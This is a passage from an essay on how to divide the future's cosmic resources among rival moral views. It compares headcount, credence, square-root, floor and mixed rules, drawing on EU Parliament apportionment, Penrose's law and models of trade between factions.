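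The pattern does not depend on the details of these cases. As the number of possible people grows, the stakes on the total view grow without limit, while on the rival views that Greaves and Ord examine, the stakes against expansion never exceed a fixed amount. The exception is critical-level views, on which an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds a set level. (The total view is the critical-level view with a level of zero.) These views also have unlimited stakes, and credences in them combine into credence in a single view. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical-level view with level α should act as if she had 50% credence in a view with level α/5. If most future lives would fall below that combined level, the same reasoning counts against expansion.

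If the decision-maker in the four-view example cut her credence in total utilitarianism from 50% to 1%, the credence rule would cut that view's share from 10 billion galaxies to 200 million. If she maximized expected value instead, she might still give that view nearly all of them.

Greaves and Ord don't think their result refutes expected value. They think an honest enquirer should have at least about 1% credence in total or critical-level views, and they compare acting on such a credence to insuring a house. They are less comfortable when the credence can be arbitrarily small. Kaczmarek and colleagues press this worry with the example of a charity that converts people to a religion and so, according to the religion, saves them from eternal damnation. A donor who maximizes expected value may have to support the charity instead of buying malaria nets, even if she has almost no faith in the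 religion. Under the credence rule, if her credence in the religion is one in a million, it gets a millionth of her money.

Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author, has made the opposite complaint, that splitting resources loses value by a linear consequentialist's own standards. Investors diversify because they dislike risk, and donors often do so because the first dollars to a cause do more good than later ones. Neither reason applies to a linear view. In the four-view example, total utilitarianism gets 50% of the resources, so by its standards the split achieves 50% of the possible value, plus any good the other shares happen to do.

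Defenders of the credence rule can reply to Shulman that sharing is wrong according to each theory, but that the question is what someone who isn't sure of any of them should do. This doesn't fully answer the objection. If that person has 60% credence in one linear view and 40% in another, and as much is at stake on each, a split has a lower expected value than giving everything to the first. The gambler with the biased coin makes the same mistake. Defenders therefore have to show that moral uncertainty is unlike uncertainty about a coin.

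Plant compares a case in which a person can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion with one in which she can save one life or convert someone to a religion. She gives one-in-a-million credence to the religion's claim that a conversion is worth a billion lives. Plant thinks that the gamble is reasonable and the conversion is not, because the gamble has a small chance of achieving something certainly valuable, while the conversion would certainly achieve something that is very probably worthless.

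Lloyd adds that one justification for maximizing expected value applies to repeated bets but not here. Over many rolls of a die, the policy with the best average almost always does best. But a true moral theory is true every time, so mistakes don't average out across 20 billion galaxies that all depend on the same moral question. This removes one argument for expected value, but many people also accept expected value for factual gambles they will take only once.

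The deepest disagreement is about whether different theories' stakes have a common scale. Lloyd denies that they do, using the total view and the average view, on which only average happiness counts, as his example. Suppose the world's population rises from 6 to 24 billion while average happiness halves. If one unit of total happiness on the total view matters as much as one unit of average happiness on the average view, the total view has 12 billion times as much at stake. Counting each unit of average happiness as 12 billion units of total happiness would balance the views in this case. But at that rate, if a village of 100 people grew to 400 while its average happiness halved, the average view would have 60 million times as much at stake. Lloyd concludes that no rate is plausible in all cases.

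His argument is weaker against the calculations above. The total view and the person-affecting view can give the same weight to improving an existing person's life and differ only on who else counts, so they seem to share a common scale. Lloyd resists a similar comparison between a utilitarianism that counts animals and one that counts only humans, because the second arguably gives humans more weight. That is possible but seems strained. The credence rule is easiest to defend for someone who thinks the stakes of different moral views cannot be compared at all. Anyone who defends it while accepting even rough comparisons has to explain why those comparisons should not affect the shares.

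### Variants of a theory, and theories that nobody holds

The credence rule is hard to manipulate by relabelling because splitting a theory into variants doesn't change its total credence, as in the earlier case of consequentialism listed as three versions. If every theory instead got an equal share, a philosopher could split total utilitarianism into five versions and raise its share from 25% (one view in four) to 62.5% (five in eight). Every theorist would then have a reason to multiply versions of her own theory. Lloyd's investors made this kind of error when they let the number of funds on offer guide how they divided their money.

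This protection works only if the decision-maker is consistent. She may be tempted to give each newly listed version a little extra credence, which would raise the total. The theory of Kaczmarek and colleagues also has a gap, because it divides the gains from any bargain by a form of Nash's rule that leaves out the credences. A theory listed twice would have two representatives and would count twice in the bargaining, although its starting share would not change. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by using the credences as exponents. If x is a theory's gain from the bargain, two copies with credences of 0.3 and 0.2 contribute x^0.3 × x^0.2 = x^0.5, the same as one copy with a credence of 0.5.

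A theory with no adherents can get a share under the credence rule, whereas the headcount rule gives it zero because nᵢ = 0. Greaves and Ord mention a population theory called Geometrism, which one philosopher described in 1991 and nobody seriously advocated. A decision-maker who gave it 1% credence would set aside 200 million galaxies for it. For someone who thinks that humanity's moral opinions are still immature, this is the credence rule's main advantage, though it may look absurd. The view that slavery is always wrong once had very few adherents, so the headcount rule would have given it almost nothing at the time.

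The same feature can be dangerous. Greaves and Ord also mention a "Reverse Total View", which they call completely implausible, on which every outcome is exactly as bad as the total view takes it to be good. If the decision-maker gave it even a one-in-a-million credence, it would get 20,000 galaxies, and by its standard the best use of them would be to fill them with misery. In Lloyd's theory, the other owners could give its owner some of their resources to do something else, but they would be preventing an atrocity that is possible only because of the rule. Excluding such views or ignoring very small credences would be better, but the decision-maker would then need a further principle for deciding which views or credences to leave out.

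### Whose credences?

Jane may split her money according to her own doubts because the money is hers. Lloyd's owners likewise receive shares of the decision-maker's own resources. But the resources of the long-term future belong to everyone, and neither argument explains why one person's opinions should settle their use. Torn Up supports only the conclusion that each person should divide her own share by her own credences. Dividing everyone's resources by one person's credences also creates a practical problem, because anyone who wanted more for her view would need to persuade only that person.

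One reply is that the decision-maker is a trustee, who manages property that is not hers and has to use her own judgement. But a trustee normally judges how to serve the beneficiaries' aims, not which aims are worth serving. If the beneficiaries want a park, she should maintain it even if she thinks parks are worthless. The reply works better for people who do not exist yet, because nobody can ask them what they want and someone has to estimate what would be good for them. Even then, it supports acting on their probable interests, and does not obviously support giving half the universe to total utilitarianism just because the trustee finds it convincing.

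Another option is an expert panel, whose averaged credences would depend less on one person's quirks. The members could publish their reasons and answer critics. But the shares would depend heavily on which experts were chosen. Greaves and Ord say that a sizeable minority of theorists accept the total view, and its support among the general public may well be much lower. So a panel of population ethicists might give it many times the share that a panel of religious leaders would. Weather forecasters can be judged by their record, but there is no agreed way to check whether moral experts have been right. Without one, whoever appoints the panel would largely determine the shares.

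*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) addresses the question for AI agents that learn by trial and reward and are uncertain among several moral theories. It assumes fixed credences and suggests taking them from the system designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. The designer's beliefs may be good enough for an experiment, but using them to divide all future resources would give one engineer's convictions enormous power. A survey is easier to justify, and it leads to the third reply, which is to pool everyone's credences.

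The simplest way to pool credences is to average them. Let cᵢₖ be the credence of person k in view i, and let N people be on the register. Then

share of view i = (c_i1 + c_i2 + … + c_iN) / N

This is also what happens if everyone gets an equal share of the resources and divides it as Jane would. If everyone is certain of one view, it reduces to the headcount rule. Suppose instead that each person in the four-view example has 80% credence in her own view and spreads the other 20% evenly over the remaining three:

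| Moral view | Headcount rule | Pooled credences | The decision-maker's credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional religious | 55% | 47% | 5% |
| Common-sense welfare | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| Nature-centred | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Total utilitarianism | 2% | 8% | 50% |

By the measure that put the two original rules 60% apart, the pooled division is about 11% away from the headcount rule and about 49% away from the decision-maker's credences. Pooling therefore meets the objection but gives up most of what made the credence rule distinctive, because popular views get large shares whether or not they are likely to be true. It still resembles the credence rule in that views with few or no adherents can get more than their headcount share. Total utilitarianism gets four times its headcount share, because the 98% of people who do not hold it give it a credence of almost 7%, and a view that nobody holds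 would get 1% if everyone thought it had a 1% chance of being correct.

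## Rules between the two: floors, square roots and mixtures

Pooling everyone's credences raises total utilitarianism's share from 2% to 8% only because other people have doubts about their own views. Other rules favour small views deliberately. A square-root rule divides resources by number of adherents but gives larger groups less per member. A floor guarantees a minimum to every view or every person, and a mixture averages the headcount and credence shares. Politicians have more experience of such rules than philosophers do, mostly from allocating seats in parliaments.

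### Degressive proportionality in the European Parliament

The European Union divides the seats in its parliament among countries by degressive proportionality, which gives larger groups larger shares, but less per member. In 2011, when the Union had 501 million people and its parliament up to 751 seats, a strictly proportional division would have given Germany about 123 seats and Malta 0.6.

The European Council (2023), made up of the Union's national leaders, restated the treaty rule when it fixed the seats for 2024 to 2029. The European Parliament may have at most 750 members plus its president, and each country gets between 6 and 96 seats. Before rounding, a member from a larger country must represent more citizens than a member from a smaller one, and a larger country must be entitled to more seats. Of the 720 seats, Germany now has 96, France 81, and Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta 6 each.

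Many different divisions meet these conditions, so politicians have bargained over the numbers. In 2011 a parliamentary committee asked seven mathematicians and a political scientist for a formula that would end the bargaining. Their answer, in Grimmett, Laslier and colleagues (2011), *The Allocation Between the EU Member States of the Seats*, is known as the Cambridge Compromise. A country with population p gets

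seats = 5 + p/d, rounded up, with a maximum of 96

The divisor d is the number that makes the seats total 751. For the populations of the time, it was 819,000. Poland, with 38.2 million people, would get 5 + 46.6 = 51.6 seats, rounded up to 52. Malta would get 6. Germany would get 105, but the maximum is 96. Each German member would then represent about 852,000 people and each Maltese member about 69,000.

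Grimmett and colleagues note that the five base seats fit the Union's description of itself as a union of states, which are equal in international law, and of citizens, who are equal in a democracy. The base seats represent the states and the rest represent the citizens. A division among moral views could likewise give each view an equal base and divide the rest in proportion to adherents.

But a moral view is not much like a state. Malta's government signed the treaties, whereas nobody has signed anything for the nature-centred view, and its adherents may have no claim as a group beyond their individual claims. Someone could instead defend the base as insurance, since a view with few adherents may be right, but that is a reason to give more to views that are more likely to be right, and an equal base gives every view the same.

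Degressive proportionality is harder to satisfy when seats must be whole numbers. Grimmett and colleagues imagine a parliament of 105 seats for five countries with populations between 10.0 and 11.3 million, where each country must get 21. If the parliament gains one seat, it has to go to Greece, the largest of the five, but then a Greek member represents fewer people than a Belgian one, which the condition forbids. They therefore recommended testing the condition before rounding, as the European Council's definition now does. Rounding would hardly matter with 20 billion galaxies to divide.

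The Cambridge formula is one of many that qualify. Grimmett (2011), in *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise*, observes that any rule qualifies if seats never fall as population rises and the curve of seats against population never gets steeper. For example, a rule could raise every population to some power below 1 and divide the seats in proportion to the results. Grimmett, Oelbermann and Pukelsheim (2011), in *A Power-Weighted Variant of the EU27 Cambridge Compromise*, do roughly this, shrinking the large populations until the largest country gets exactly 96 seats without a cap. The Cambridge group preferred a straight line because the choice of a power is arbitrary and hard to explain to citizens. The *Report on Constituency Delineation and Seat Allocation* describes the conflict with equal voting power, which supports seats in proportion to population. The power method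 departs further from proportionality than the Cambridge method does.

The politicians adopted neither. According to Grimmett, only one speaker in the committee's second debate supported the Cambridge Compromise, apart from the member in charge of the proposal. Under it, France would have gone from 74 seats to 85 and Hungary from 22 to 18, and representatives of several medium-sized countries were firmly opposed. *Degressive representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019-2024* (2018) reports that the committee heard four proposals at a workshop in 2017, including the Cambridge one again, and accepted none of them. A committee draft from the European Parliament (2024) returned to the idea of a permanent system, and the European Council has asked for a method by the end of 2026.

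People who already know the size of their group judge a formula by how much it gives them. Adherents of moral views would probably do the same, which is a reason to choose the formula before anyone counts them.

### Penrose's square-root law

The British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose published a separate argument for the square root, a power of ½, in a 1946 paper on majority voting.

Suppose n people vote yes or no, each as if by tossing a fair coin, and n is odd. One voter decides the result only if all the others split exactly in half. Call the number of others 2m. They can split evenly in (2m)!/(m!)² ways out of 2^(2m), and a standard approximation for factorials turns this fraction into 1/√(πm). Since m is about n/2,

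chance that one voter is decisive ≈ √(2/(πn))

With 101 voters, the chance that a given voter is decisive is about 8%. With a million it is about 1 in 1,250, and with 100 million about 1 in 12,500. A population 100 times larger makes each voter only 10 times less likely to be decisive.

Suppose each country sends a delegate to an assembly, and the delegate casts all the country's votes the way its majority wants. A citizen changes the outcome only if she is decisive at home and her country is decisive in the assembly. Her chance of being decisive at home is proportional to 1/√n, where n is her country's population. All citizens therefore have equal influence only if a country's chance of being decisive in the assembly is proportional to √n. In an assembly of many countries, that chance is usually close to proportional to the country's votes, so a country with four times the population should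 have twice the votes.

Two members of the Cambridge group, Słomczyński and Życzkowski, had already proposed a square-root system for the Council of the European Union, where each government casts its country's vote as a block. Members of the Parliament do not vote as national blocks, so Penrose's law does not determine how to divide its seats.

Applied to moral views, the rule is

share of view i = √nᵢ / (√n₁ + √n₂ + …)

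In the four-view example, the shares are 42.2% for the traditional religious view, 33.7% for the common-sense welfare view, 16.1% for the nature-centred view and 8.0% for total utilitarianism.

### Votes and galaxies

Penrose's argument does not carry over well to dividing a resource, because the square root comes from disagreement inside each country. When a million people vote at random, the average margin between yes and no is only about 800, since almost all the votes cancel out. A delegate who casts a million votes because of that margin greatly exaggerates the country's support, and the square root corrects for this. Adherents of the same moral view do not cancel each other out, because they agree about what is worth bringing about. If 5.5 billion people want the same thing, the margin is 5.5 billion, and the same reasoning supports weights in proportion to the number of adherents.

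Most votes in a yes-or-no election change nothing, but when resources are divided by headcount, each person adds exactly 1/N to her view's share. In the four-view example, that is two galaxies per person. The square-root rule would give about 1.5 galaxies per adherent of the religious view and 8 per total utilitarian. Penrose meant his square-root formula to give individuals equal influence, but here it makes their influence unequal.

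The law is more relevant to choices that cannot be split, such as what should stand on a contested holy site. If trustees for each view voted on such choices, square-root weights might be fair, provided the adherents of each view disagreed among themselves much as citizens of a country do. Square-root weights would not be fair if the adherents of each view were united.

In *Optimal Apportionment* (2013), Koriyama, Laslier, Macé and Treibich give a later argument for degressive proportionality that does not depend on decisive voters. They assume that a citizen benefits when collective decisions match her wishes, and that each further match benefits her less. The rule that maximizes total benefit then gives smaller constituencies more weight per head.

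It is possible to adapt this idea to galaxies. Let sᵢ be the share of view i, and suppose that each adherent gets satisfaction u(sᵢ) from it, with the same curve u for everyone. A planner wants to maximize

n₁u(s₁) + n₂u(s₂) + …

At the best division, moving one galaxy from any view to another gains nothing, so nᵢ times the slope of u at sᵢ must be the same for every view. If the slope is 1/s^ρ, where ρ measures how fast extra resources lose their value, then sᵢ is proportional to nᵢ^(1/ρ).

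With ρ = 2, doubling a view's share cuts the value of one more galaxy to a quarter, and the best division is proportional to the square root of each view's number of adherents. With ρ = 1, the value falls by half, which gives the headcount rule. With ρ = ½, shares are proportional to the squares of the numbers, which favours large groups, and the four views get 70%, 28%, 1.5% and 0.1%. If satisfaction is linear in resources (ρ = 0), the most popular view gets everything.

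The case for helping small groups depends on how quickly views become satisfied, and the square root is right only for one particular speed. It also depends on adding up people's satisfactions, which someone who believes people have equal claims to direct resources need not accept. Assuming the same curve for all views is also unrealistic, since satiable and linear views have very different curves.

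### The rules applied to the four views

With a floor, each view gets a fixed fraction f, and the rest follows the headcount. If there are k views,

share of view i = f + (1 − k × f) × nᵢ/N

With four views and a floor of 5%, the floors use up 20% of all resources and the headcount divides the other 80%. This is the Cambridge formula without rounding or a maximum. An equal mixture of headcount and credence is

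share of view i = ½ × nᵢ/N + ½ × cᵢ

The last two rows of the table use the measure from the first section, the fraction of all resources that changes hands between two divisions.

| Moral view | Headcount | Square root | 5% floor | Equal mixture | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional religious | 55% | 42.2% | 49% | 30% | 5% |
| Common-sense welfare | 35% | 33.7% | 33% | 30% | 25% |
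| Nature-centred | 8% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 14% | 20% |
| Total utilitarianism | 2% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 26% | 50% |
| *Gap from headcount* | 0% | 14% | 8% | 30% | 60% |
| *Gap from credence* | 60% | 46% | 52% | 30% | 0% |

The square-root and floor rules stay close to the headcount because they don't use credences. In this example they move the shares towards the decision-maker's credences only because the views she favours have few adherents. If she favoured the religious view, they would move the shares away from her credences.

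Another way to set a floor is to divide by headcount and then raise only the views that fall short. Total utilitarianism would rise from 2% to 5%, and the others would shrink slightly to 53.3%, 33.9% and 7.8%. Grimmett and colleagues considered the equivalent for the European Parliament and rejected it, partly because a substantial number of countries would end up with exactly six seats. Applied to moral views, this rule would give a view with one adherent as much as a view with 500 million.

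A floor can also protect popular views under the credence rule. With a 5% floor for each view and the remaining 80% divided by credence, the shares are 9%, 25%, 21% and 45%. The religious view's share rises from 5% to 9%, and total utilitarianism's falls from 50% to 45%.

But a floor that ignores both numbers of adherents and credences is dangerous. A 5% floor would give a billion galaxies to Greaves and Ord's "Reverse Total View", on which misery is good, even if the decision-maker thought that view very improbable. So floors need a rule about which views qualify. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest one element of such a rule. They think measures against the very efficient production of bad lives belong in any consensus policy, since people can thrive without such lives and very many moral views condemn producing them.

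### What a group gains by splitting

A serious weakness of square roots and floors is that a group can get more by registering as several groups. Suppose the religious view in the four-view example registers as five denominations of 1.1 billion people each. Under the square-root rule, their combined share rises from 42.2% to 62%. With a 5% floor, it rises from 49% to 58%, because the eight floors now take up 40% of the resources and five of them go to the religious denominations. Both rules were meant to help small groups, but here they give the largest group more than the 55% it would get by headcount. Total utilitarianism's share falls from 8.0% to 5.3% under the square-root rule and from 6.6% to 6.2% with the floor.

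The floor rule fails if the splitting continues. With 17 denominations there are 20 views, whose 5% floors use up all the resources, and the denominations together get 85%.

The same arithmetic appears in the Cambridge Compromise. On the 2011 figures, Greece, Belgium and Portugal together have 32.8 million people and would get 56 seats, while Poland has 38.2 million and would get 52. Enlargement has a similar effect without anyone planning it. If six Western Balkan countries joined, the treaty minimum alone would give them a total of 36 seats, while the Netherlands, which has roughly as many people as the six combined, has 31.

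No adjustment of the curve removes this incentive, because a group can gain by splitting under any rule that gives smaller groups more per member. If a rule depends only on group size, it prevents groups from gaining by either splitting or merging only when two groups together always get the sum of what they would get separately, which makes shares proportional to numbers. If everyone exploited a square-root rule fully, each person would register as a separate view with an equal share, giving the same result as the headcount rule. In practice, well-organised groups would split sooner than others and gain at their expense.

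The European Union can tolerate the problem because countries rarely split, and a new country can join only if all existing members consent. The boundaries between moral views are much less clear. Catholics and Protestants might honestly count themselves as one view or as two, and total utilitarians disagree about animals and suffering. The officials who keep the list of views could count two views as one if both would use resources in the same way. But a denomination can always adopt a small difference, such as temples that face another direction, and the officials would have to judge whether it matters.

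A simpler remedy is to cap the total share set aside for floors, which Grimmett and colleagues discuss for a growing European Union. If minimum seats could take up no more than 25% of the parliament, for example, the minimum would stay at 6 per country with 27 to 31 countries and fall to 5 with 32 to 37. In the four-view example, the decision-maker could set aside 20% for floors and divide it equally among however many views register. If the religious view split into five denominations, each of the eight views would get a floor of 2.5%. The denominations would have 56.5% altogether, 7.5 percentage points more than the religious view would get undivided, but they could never get more than 64% however often they split. However, the smaller views' floors would shrink whenever another view split.

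### Floors for people

If the floor belongs to each person instead of each view, splitting a view gains nothing, because the number of people stays the same. Bostrom and Shulman propose floors of this kind. They argue that all of humanity should have a significant part of the benefits if the future goes well, and list three minimum levels, starting with the one they think has the strongest case:

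- everyone gets access to at least a fantastically good life;
- everyone gets at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, if no extraterrestrials have claims on it;
- existing humanity controls a significant fraction of all resources, perhaps 10%, with broad distribution.

(They would also reserve part of humanity's allocation for past generations.)

If the reachable universe contains 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, a quadrillionth of it is 2 million stars. Giving that much to each of 10 billion people would take 200,000 galaxies, or 0.001% of the total. The 10% for existing humanity is 10,000 times as much, and would give each person a fifth of a galaxy if shared equally. Bostrom and Shulman do not derive either number from a theory. The quadrillionth is small enough that people with almost any moral view would not miss it, whereas a total utilitarian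 would count 10% as a real loss.

These floors do not specify how to use the remaining resources, so they are compatible with either the headcount rule or the credence rule. Bostrom and Shulman add that a broad range of values, including religious ones, should have some influence on the future, but they do not guarantee any view a minimum share.

Shulman and Bostrom's best-known proposal, which gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans, also works as a floor. They recommend it as a bargain to make before anyone knows who will prevail. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of getting everything. By its own standard, each then expects about half of what it could have. If Shulman and Bostrom are right that the split nearly satisfies both sides, each does better by accepting it than by gambling. Both authors also recommend the split to anyone who wants to hedge against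 moral error or reflect the variety of people's views.

This floor is the amount that nearly satisfies the human-centred view, regardless of numbers or credences, so it works only if that view is satiable. In the four-view example, 98% of people reject total utilitarianism, and this rule could leave them with 2 million galaxies out of 20 billion. Those who want comfortable lives would hardly notice. But if adherents of the religious view think that God should be honoured everywhere, they would lose nearly everything they care about.

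Shulman and Bostrom think such a future is easier to describe than to maintain. Once super-beneficiaries exist in large numbers, they may have both the power and a moral argument to take the last 0.01% from humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of contented digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. They concede that the human share might not be optimal according to fundamental moral theory, and compare it to the protection that societies give, at some expense, to the elderly, the white rhino and the British royal family. A floor based on people's claims would have a stronger justification, because those people could demand it as their due.

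### Mixing headcount and credence

Under the equal mixture, a view gains nothing by splitting. If the religious view is counted as five denominations, each has 11% of the people and, provided the decision-maker is consistent, 1% of her credence. Each gets 6%, so together they still get 30%. The mixture also guarantees every view at least half of what it would get under the rule that suits it better. That is 27.5% for the religious view and 25% for total utilitarianism.

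The simplest justification for a mixture is uncertainty about which rule is right. Suppose a decision-maker has 50% credence that people have equal claims to direct the future's resources, and 50% that resources should be divided in proportion to each view's probability. If she applies Proportionality to the two rules, as Jane does to two charities, she divides half the resources by number of adherents and half by credence. A mixture could also be read as a forecast that people's views will partly converge.

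Nothing in the arguments for the two rules says that the weights should be equal. If w is the weight on the headcount,

share of view i = w × nᵢ/N + (1 − w) × cᵢ

In the four-view example, each 10 percentage points of weight moved from headcount to credence shifts 6% of all resources. A decision-maker who wants more for total utilitarianism can get it by lowering w, without changing her credence in any moral view. Her credences still matter too. If a zealot certain of the nature-centred view replaced her, the equal mixture would reallocate 40% of the resources, half as much as the pure credence rule would. People who reject the credence rule because one person's opinions should not decide how everyone's property is used will object to the equal mixture for the same reason, since it still lets one person decide the use of half of that property.

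Multiplying the two shares is an alternative to averaging them. If each view's share is proportional to √(nᵢ/N × cᵢ), the four views get 24%, 43%, 18% and 15%. The common-sense welfare view gets by far the most because it is the only one with both many adherents and fairly high credence. A view with no adherents or no credence gets nothing. But under this rule, views can gain by merging. If the common-sense welfare view and total utilitarianism were counted as one view, their combined share would rise from about 57% to 64%. Averaging avoids this, because a merged view gets exactly the sum of its parts.

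## When the choice of rule changes the outcome

Headcount, credence and the rules between them all set starting shares, which the holders may be able to trade. In the four-view example, switching between the headcount and credence rules moves 60% of all resources. After trade, that switch could change almost nothing or nearly everything about who ends up with what, depending on what people want the resources for.

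### Nearby and distant resources

The most favourable case for trade comes from *Stratified Utopia*, which separates "mundane" values, such as raising children or enjoying a party, from "exotic" ones, such as maximizing total wellbeing. Mundane values are satiable and concern things close to Earth in space and time. Exotic values are linear in resources and not attached to place, so remote galaxies and the far future suit them well. In a stratified utopia, mundane values get the nearby resources and exotic values get the distant ones.

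The author illustrates this with two sides whose preferences mirror each other. Let n be the fraction of all nearby resources that a side holds, and d the fraction of all distant resources. Then

mundane side's value = 100n + d

exotic side's value = n + 100d

If each side holds half of everything, each has a value of 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each has a value of 100. According to the paper, two standard bargaining rules lead from the equal split to this second division.

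A market leads to the same swap from very unequal starting points. Suppose the mundane side starts with a fraction w of the nearby resources and the same fraction of the distant ones, and the exotic side has the rest. A competitive equilibrium is a price at which one side wants to sell exactly what the other wants to buy. Let p be the price of nearby resources, so that 1% of everything nearby costs p% of everything distant. In a complete swap, the mundane side sells all its distant resources (w) and buys the exotic side's nearby resources (1 − w). The two must be worth the same:

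p × (1 − w) = w, so p = w / (1 − w)

The mundane side gains by buying at any price below 100, and the exotic side gains by selling at any price above 1/100. The complete swap is therefore an equilibrium when w is between 1/101 and 100/101, or about 1% and 99%.

| Mundane side's starting share | Price of nearby resources | Mundane side's value before and after trade | Exotic side's value before and after trade |
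|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.5 → 50.5 | 100.5 → 100.5 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 2 → 100 | 99 → 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 50.5 → 100 | 50.5 → 100 |
| 98% | 49 | 99 → 100 | 2 → 100 |

If the mundane side starts with between 1% and 99%, its share affects only the price, so a rule that gives it 2% leads to the same future as one that gives it 98%. Below 1%, the mundane side ends up with less than it wants, because the exotic side would stop selling if the price fell any further.

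The range is this wide only because the preferences are so strong. If the mundane side valued nearby resources just 10 times as much as distant ones, an exotic side that started with 2% would end up with 22% of the distant resources instead of all of them.

The calculation also assumes that many people trade separately and compete. Suppose the mundane side starts with 98% and bargains as a single bloc. It could offer distant resources amounting to 0.02% of the total for everything nearby that the exotic side owns. The exotic side would be no worse off than without a deal, so it might accept. The mundane side would have a value of about 101 instead of 100, and the exotic side about 2 instead of 100. A small group's prospects can therefore depend on whether a large group with little to gain bargains hard.

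### How the trade could fail

*Stratified Utopia* gives the scenario it describes only about a 5% chance. This is the product of four rough guesses: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence at the time, 45% that the two still favor different things, and 30% that the arrangement lasts.

Ordinary desires could create demand for distant galaxies. People who want to be richer than their rivals have no natural stopping point, and someone might tell an AI system to make as much money as possible. The author replies that people show off with expensive things rather than large quantities of cheap ones, and distant stars would be cheap. Rivals would also have a reason to agree to stop, since a race for status leaves nobody better off.

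A contract covering billions of years is hard to enforce. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a region 110 million light-years across that includes the Milky Way. Delegates from the edge would need 55 million years to reach the centre, even travelling as radio signals. Checking that the inhabitants of distant galaxies were complying would also be hard, because they might destroy the inspectors. Tomasik concludes that the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave.

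Tomasik suggests that factions could take separate regions, or that every probe could carry the same agreed mixture of factions. The mixture would make it harder to cheat by grabbing extra territory. But it would also give distant galaxies to factions with mundane values, which have no use for them, and so lose most of the benefit of the swap.

### Views that compete for the same galaxies

Now suppose that two religions each want as many galaxies as possible devoted to worshipping their own god, and that neither cares which galaxies it gets. Both views are linear, so a religion that loses one percentage point of share loses one percentage point of value by its own standard. Neither has a galaxy that the other values more, so no trade can benefit both, and the choice between headcount and credence has its full effect.

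Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill use a similar example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, although her view looks much more like Bob's. People who care about the same part of the world but disagree about what to do with it have the least to offer each other.

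Some factions with linear views can still trade. In one of Tomasik's examples, one faction wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs planets for their iron and carbon, while another wants to run simulations of flourishing lives and needs stars for their energy. The first faction can trade its stars for the second's planets.

Two sides may also find a use of resources that suits both. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good, and suggest that people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree on a society whose members have both. Tomasik describes a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 50% of what it wants. If they instead agreed to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that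 ecologists care about least, each side might get about 60% of what it wants.

The gain in this example is modest, and two equal sides could at best double their value, because each already has half. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that linear views will often find even modest gains. The best use of a galaxy on one such view is probably very specific, and a compromise between two specific designs may be poor by both standards. They therefore think the share of resources a linear view controls before any trade is crucial.

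A linear view's share of the linear views' combined resources matters most, because people with satiable views would sell distant galaxies cheaply. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if 1 person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists would make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences. That implies that only about one person in ten has roughly linear preferences. The proportion might grow as people become very rich and run out of other things to buy, since some selfish wishes are also linear, such as wanting ever more copies of oneself or more galaxies than a rival.

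On some moral views, a gamble for all the resources is better than a guaranteed share. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks that a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. Half of the universe's matter would give this person a quarter of the possible value, whereas a 50% chance of getting all of it has an expected value of half. Two such people would rather hold a lottery than divide the resources, and their starting shares would set their chances of winning.

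### Threats and concentrated power

Trade can also make things worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a case in which Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Even if he complies and she keeps her word, he would probably prefer that she had never existed.

Under either rule, then, a view's share may be used to threaten people who have more to lose, rather than for what the view recommends. Carrying out such threats could do enormous damage even if it took few resources. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of resources spent on causing suffering does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on happiness does good. Carrying out threats with 1% of all resources would then more than cancel the good done with the other 99%.

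People with decent moral views may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who are. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not studied the problem in depth, and that there is little public writing on it, partly because discussing threats may encourage them. They still recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. They are unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

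Trade can multiply a small share of resources, but it can't help a view that starts with none. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if a handful of people controlled the future, the correct moral view might have no adherents among them. The headcount rule avoids this if anyone on the register holds the view. But if one person in a million held it, trade based on the 100-to-1 preferences above would still leave it with only about 0.01% of the distant resources. The credence rule could give it much more if the decision-maker has heard of it and takes it seriously.

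Tomasik thinks any real compromise will reflect each side's chance of winning a fight. If he is right, strong groups may reject their share under the credence rule, just as they may under the headcount rule.

### Goods that everyone values a little

In the cases so far, each side has one main aim, but most people also have private wishes. These wishes create a problem for the per-person version of the headcount rule, in which everyone controls an equal share. Davidson, Taylor and MacAskill describe this problem in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026).

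In one thought experiment, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill hers with simulated copies of herself or with something everybody values, such as civilisations of happy people. A galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 to each person, while a galaxy of an owner's copies is worth 1,000 to her and nothing to anyone else. Everyone's values are linear, so two galaxies of a good are worth twice as much as one.

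| What the owners do | Value to each owner |
|---|---|
| Everyone makes copies | 1,000 |
| Everyone provides the shared good | 1,000,000 |
| One owner makes copies, the rest provide the shared good | 1,000,999 to her, 999,999 to each of the others |

If all the owners provided the shared good, each would be 1,000 times better off by her own standard. But each does better by making copies, whatever the others do, so they all make copies. Forethought calls such a shared good a moral public good. Providing it jointly is worthwhile whenever the number of owners is greater than the factor by which each values her private good over the shared one, which is 1,000 here.

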